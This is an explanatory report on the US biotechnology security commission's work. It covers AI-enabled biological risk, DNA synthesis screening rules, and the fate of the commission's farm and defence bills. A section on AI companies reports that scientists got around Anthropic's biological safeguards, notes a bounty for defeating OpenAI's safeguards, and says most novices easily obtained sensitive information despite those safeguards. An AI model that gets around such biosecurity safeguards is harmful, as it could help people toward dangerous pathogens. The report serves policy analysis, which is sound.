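The staff were most clearly right about experts with design tools. In January 2024 the staff said that research had "yet to show" whether risky AI-designed sequences would work. Researchers have since used two design tools, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The new viruses are not a threat to people, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments. But the result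 shows that AI can design a whole virus, at least a small and well-understood one.

### What AI companies did

The companies became more cautious than the staff had been. Anthropic ran its own trials before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists a 2.53-fold improvement for people using that model. Zhang and colleagues write that this finding helped lead Anthropic to release the model under stricter safeguards. They add that such company trials have been extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

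Safeguards on AI models are uneven. All seven of the models that refused Cai and colleagues' tasks came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported working scientists getting around its biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant harm. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general method of defeating its biological safeguards.

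Design tools are harder to control, because many come from academic groups that publish their work openly. A developer cannot recall a tool that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can block a user of its chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, which found that 61.5 percent of the tools the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

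### The policy options and the April 2024 reply

NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the fourth staff paper, is mostly about promoting research. The staff suggested a central office to collect and standardise biological data, a high-performance computing cluster for biology, and a national network of cloud laboratories, where researchers run experiments remotely on shared equipment. They also proposed a "sandbox" at the Defense Department, a partnership with industry to try out near-term uses of AI in biotechnology. Congress later enacted a version of the sandbox.

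Two of the options concern oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could set up an independent group to assess the risks of AI models. Agencies, developers and scientific journals could also agree on standards for publishing potentially harmful computer code. The staff worried that slow assessments "might stifle innovation". They also wanted the government to compare American progress with that of its rivals, so that it could adjust its oversight to avoid giving up any competitive advantage.

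Four organisations replied jointly in April 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biological programme of NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative) and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Their *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) supported most of the staff's ideas. It asked the Commission to put preventing pandemics first and to concentrate on AI that could make it easier to bring back viruses no longer in circulation or to create new ones able to cause a pandemic.

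The four organisations mainly asked that developers of highly capable models be required to test them for pandemic-level risks before release, and that every company selling made-to-order DNA be required to screen its orders and customers. They also thought publication standards would come too late, because researchers share dangerous information with colleagues before they publish, and preferred a government review before the work begins. They thought cloud laboratories needed checks on users and samples before the network opened, or at the latest when it opened.

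The sharpest disagreement was over competition. Hopkins and colleagues accepted that the government should know how the United States compares with other countries, but wrote that this should not be the main basis for oversight. They are right, because how dangerous a model is does not depend on whether China has one like it, though a rival's progress may affect what a restriction would achieve. To address the worry about innovation, they proposed keeping the rules narrow so that most work in AI and biology would face no new burden. This is sensible if regulators can identify the dangerous models quickly, which the staff also wanted their assessment group to do. The staff's concern about innovation applies more to the broader proposal to review research before it starts, since that could delay a lot of harmless work.

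The worry about innovation now looks weak for DNA screening, because much of the industry wants the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for compulsory screening. Manufacturers that screen carefully have a commercial reason to support compulsory screening, since they compete with companies that save money by not doing so.

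### The final report and current policy

In its final report of April 2025, the Commission kept much of what its staff had proposed for research. It recommended a "Web of Biological Data" to give researchers a single point of access, NIST standards to make biological data ready for AI, and a network of cloud laboratories. It also moved closer to its critics on misuse. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the final report's policy agenda includes gene synthesis screening, which the Commission had only planned to study at the time of the interim report.

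The executive branch had already acted on screening. On 29 April 2024, less than three weeks after the joint reply, the White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's order on AI. It made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

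Under the new policy, researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

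*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, quotes experts who mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some key wording was vague, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that screening leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

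The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Hopkins and colleagues had asked the Commission in 2024 to avoid this gap. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Executive policy is also easy to reverse, as the fate of the 2024 framework shows.

Policy on the AI models themselves has changed much less. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI. So the testing that Hopkins and colleagues wanted to make compulsory still depends largely on the companies. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous laboratory research, including work that starts from a computer design. It prohibits purely computational research only if a country or other entity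 of concern takes part.

As a result, the United States relies heavily on DNA screening to stop the misuse of design tools, the danger the Commission's staff took most seriously. This reliance is risky because NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening software would miss. NTI proposes that NIST test the software against AI-designed sequences as part of the new law.

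## The draft laws and what became of them

The Commission's first three draft laws are about farming because the Farm Bill was up for renewal in 2023 and the Commission treats the food supply as a matter of national security. It calls the drafts "common-sense ideas" that prepare for later recommendations. None of them regulates AI or authorises spending.

### The three drafts

Under the Agriculture and National Security Act, the Secretary of Agriculture would appoint a Senior Advisor for National Security within 180 days. The adviser would represent the department at the National Security Council and look for weaknesses in the food supply. The department would also get more staff with security clearances and could exchange staff with defence and intelligence agencies. Every two years the Secretary would report to Congress on problems such as foreign purchases of farmland, control of agricultural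 data and shortages of farm supplies. The first report would also be due within 180 days, so an adviser appointed at the deadline would be too late to help with it.

The Agricultural Biotechnology Coordination Act would create an Office of Biotechnology Policy in the same department. Its director would report to the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose, and would coordinate the department's work on research, regulation, labelling and trade. Companies, farmers and academics would have one place to bring their questions. The Commission modelled the office on one for pest management that Congress created in the 1998 Farm Bill. The draft sets no deadline for opening the office.

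The Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act would set up a committee of the agencies that regulate biotechnology, chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The committee would have 90 days to publish its charter and a year to send Congress its first annual report. Congress's auditors would report on the whole system within two years. The bill leaves out human medicines that only the FDA regulates.

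### One tomato, three agencies

The Commission uses a tomato modified to resist a virus to illustrate the problem that the oversight bill is meant to address. Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant threatens the health of other plants, and the FDA considers whether it is safe to eat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is involved because a plant's built-in protection against a virus can count as a pesticide.

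The bill would give the tomato's developer a single first point of contact and clear hand-offs between agencies, which would share information and build on each other's reviews. The committee would also have 180 days to write a single test for whether a modified organism could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A tomato with a resistance gene already found in other tomatoes would pass, but one with a gene copied from a virus probably would not. Even if the tomato passed, the agencies would still review it under their rules for that kind of product. They would only have to explain how they planned to "implement or consider" the test.

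The example shows that three agencies have authority over one product, but not that this causes long delays. The agencies ask different questions and may be able to work on them at the same time. The Commission's discussion of regulation gives no figures for review times, though the bill would require the committee to publish them for at least the previous five years. It would have been better to have those figures before designing the remedy.

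The Commission's three options for wider reform would affect the tomato differently. Congress could amend individual laws, for example so that the EPA no longer had to review this kind of resistance. It could create a single review process limited to risks that an ordinary tomato doesn't pose. Or it could keep all three reviews and require the agencies to coordinate them. The draft bill mostly follows this last option, which is probably the easiest to pass because no agency loses any power, but which may also change the least.

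### Should reviews be lighter?

The main argument for lighter review is that a plant's risks depend on its traits, whatever method produced them. If a breeder could make the same tomato by crossing plants and sell it without these reviews, reviewing the edited version adds cost and very little safety. That cost is hardest on small companies, and the Commission expects gene editing to bring more companies into the market. Agencies are also short of staff, and reviewing a familiar kind of tomato takes time they could spend on something riskier.

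Critics can reply that conventional breeding is a poor standard of safety, since breeders sometimes raise a plant's natural toxins by accident. Gene editing can also combine many changes that a breeder would be unlikely to combine. A mistake may be impossible to undo once a plant or microbe is reproducing outdoors. Lighter rules at home do little for exporters if other countries keep stricter ones.

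Lighter review makes sense for small edits that copy what existing varieties have. The case for it is much weaker for crops modified to produce drugs or industrial chemicals, which could get into the food supply. The bill sensibly handles these crops separately and would have the committee identify safer host organisms and ways to keep such crops apart from others.

Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each ordered agencies to improve the system, in 2015, 2019 and 2022. Yet according to NSCEB, criticism of the system has barely changed since the 1980s. This history supports putting coordination into law, which the bill would do for the first time, but it also gives reason to doubt that another committee would achieve much.

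### The endorsements and letters

The Commission also endorsed four existing bills. One contains the exemption for plant biostimulants. The other three would renew loan guarantees for companies in the middle of the food supply chain, renew a programme that requires federal agencies to buy certain products made from biological materials, and create a synthetic biology centre in the Department of Agriculture. Commissioners had sponsored three of the four bills, so the endorsements are weaker evidence of independent support than they appear.

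The three funding letters had mixed results. A month after the commissioners wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, the department named 31 regional technology hubs, 11 of them related to biotechnology. The Commission does not show that its letter influenced the choice. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees proposed less for the Defense Production Act account than the President had requested, though more than the year before.

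### The farm bills since 2024

The four lawmakers on the Commission introduced the drafts in Congress in the spring of 2024. The Commission announced the introduction of the agricultural bills on 23 May (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces Introduction of Agricultural Bills*). The House Agriculture Committee then put some of the Commission's ideas into its Farm Bill, according to NSCEB's *Building Momentum* (2024). That bill did not pass before the Congress ended, so the sponsors had to start again in 2025.

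| Draft bill | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and National Security Act | House committee included parts in its Farm Bill | Padilla reintroduced it (S. 2694); Khanna proposed adding a House version (H.R. 7153) to the NDAA for 2027 |
| Agricultural Biotechnology Coordination Act | House committee included it in its Farm Bill | Padilla reintroduced it (S. 2692); no listed action since it went to the Senate Agriculture Committee |
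| Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act | Young introduced it in the Senate | Does not appear to be in the senators' 2025 package |

None of the three bills seems to have become law. Padilla and Young reintroduced two of them in September 2025 in a package of six bills, which they hoped to include in the next Farm Bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The new Senate version of the national security bill replaces the adviser with an Assistant Secretary, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2025). The Commission seems to have lowered the idea's priority. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* links the bill to an "additional consideration" in the final report, but links most of the others to numbered recommendations.

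The package also includes Young's National Biotechnology Safety Act, which takes a different approach to regulation. It would let the National Science Foundation fund research on the safety of modified organisms, to make approvals clearer and faster. Funding research may be a better place to start than a committee, because the argument over lighter review depends partly on such evidence.

### The defence proposals that became law

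The Commission had more success with six separate proposals it published in May 2024 for the fiscal year 2025 NDAA. They were intended to expand the Pentagon's use of biotechnology and strengthen its biotechnology workforce and management. The House passed a bill that included all six, and the Senate committee's version included five. The Commission also proposed changes to the yearly intelligence law, two of which went into a bill on reporting biotechnology threats.

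Four provisions in the final NDAA came out of this work, according to NSCEB:

- The Defense Department must publish a biotechnology roadmap every year, covering barriers to adoption, workforce needs and opportunities to work with other countries.
- The department must start a "sandbox" with industry to develop uses for AI in biotechnology, an idea from the staff's white papers.
- The intelligence agencies must carry out a rapid assessment of biotechnology in China and of what China is doing to get ahead.
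- The intelligence agencies must also write a strategy for identifying biotechnology threats, especially to supply chains.

None of the interim report's own bills are among these provisions, though people sometimes credit the report with them. The Commission traces the provisions to its May proposals in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). They are connected to the interim report more loosely, in that the Commission promised there to spend a year studying how the Pentagon uses biotechnology and made its proposals within five months.

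Three of the four provisions require documents, and only the sandbox requires practical work on biotechnology. It is unclear whether the agencies have delivered all four. The intelligence assessment and strategy may be classified, and if so the public might never see them. The yearly roadmap should be easier to check, because the law requires the department to publish it.

### The final report

The final report of April 2025 is far more ambitious. It contains 49 recommendations, and the Commission asks for at least $15 billion over five years. The research service of the U.S. Congress lists the six priorities, or pillars, under which the Commission grouped its recommendations:

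1. Make biotechnology a national priority, with a coordination office in the White House.
2. Help companies produce at scale, through simpler regulation, more private capital and protection from unfair Chinese competition.
3. Use biotechnology more in defence, under clear ethical principles.
4. Out-innovate rivals, partly by treating biological data as a strategic resource.
5. Train and recruit a larger workforce.
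6. Work with allies on markets, research and preventing misuse.

Many of the interim report's research topics became recommendations. The Commission had been studying how the government coordinates work on quantum computing, nanotechnology and AI, and it went on to propose a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. This office would take over much of the job planned for the oversight committee, since it would coordinate regulation along with research, training and security. The Commission had also been interested in loan guarantees and joint ventures, and it added a proposal for an investment fund at the Treasury that could buy shares in technology companies.

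Misuse was one of the interim report's three main headings, but none of the six pillars in the new structure is devoted to it. The Commission put biosafety and biosecurity tools under innovation, and some work on preventing misuse under cooperation with allies. Its earlier plan to study public trust and the past harms of biotechnology has no pillar either. Although the six headings emphasise growth and competition, the Commission did not drop safety, and it went further than before on DNA screening.

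The four lawmakers introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act on 9 April 2025, the day after the final report came out. It would create the coordination office to publish a national strategy every five years and report to Congress annually. NSCEB's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act 2025* (2025) puts the cost at $132 million over five years. That is less than 1 percent of the $15 billion the Commission wants, so passing the bill would settle who is in charge but leave almost all of the spending undecided.

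The bill has moved slowly. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* is a Senate committee hearing on 19 March 2026. In an interview that September with Maddox (2026), *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*, Young was still arguing for such a leader.

### The defence laws for 2026 and 2027

Congress has continued to act mainly through defence law. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, best known in this field for the BIOSECURE Act, also requires the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office to oversee research, development and purchasing, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. The Commission reported in 2023 that some parts of the department were enthusiastic about biotechnology while others ignored it, and a single office could help with that problem.

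The same law requires a report to Congress on what emerging biotechnology means for national security, with proposals to improve the department's strategy. According to *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a list from the Association of American Universities, the department must also weigh the benefits of a "grand challenge" research competition, an idea close to one in the final report. Congress made these demands only a year after ordering the yearly roadmap, perhaps to build on it or perhaps because it found the department's progress disappointing.

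The NDAA for 2027 could bring in many more of the Commission's ideas, but it has run into trouble. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debating its own version. By mid-October, that version had still passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The delay itself is not unusual, since the previous two defence laws were signed in late December.

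House members submitted 13 biotechnology amendments that NSCEB links to its recommendations. Besides Khanna's farm security bill, they include the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, two proposals for plants where companies could test production at larger scale, and a project to sequence the genomes of wildlife on public land. The list does not show which amendments the House adopted.

### Why the Commission is still open

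In December 2023 the Commission expected to close in June 2026. The law gave it 18 months after its final report, which it planned to submit in December 2024. Because the final report came out in April 2025, the same rule would have kept the Commission open until October 2026 without any extension.

The NDAA for 2025 instead fixed the Commission's closing date at 31 December 2026, less than three months later than the old rule would have allowed. Khanna's bill proposed the same date and would also have made late appointments valid. Under the original law, leaders who missed the appointment deadline lost their right to choose members, and the Commission lost those seats.

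The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the Commission is due to close. Any of the Commission's bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them without help from the Commission's staff.
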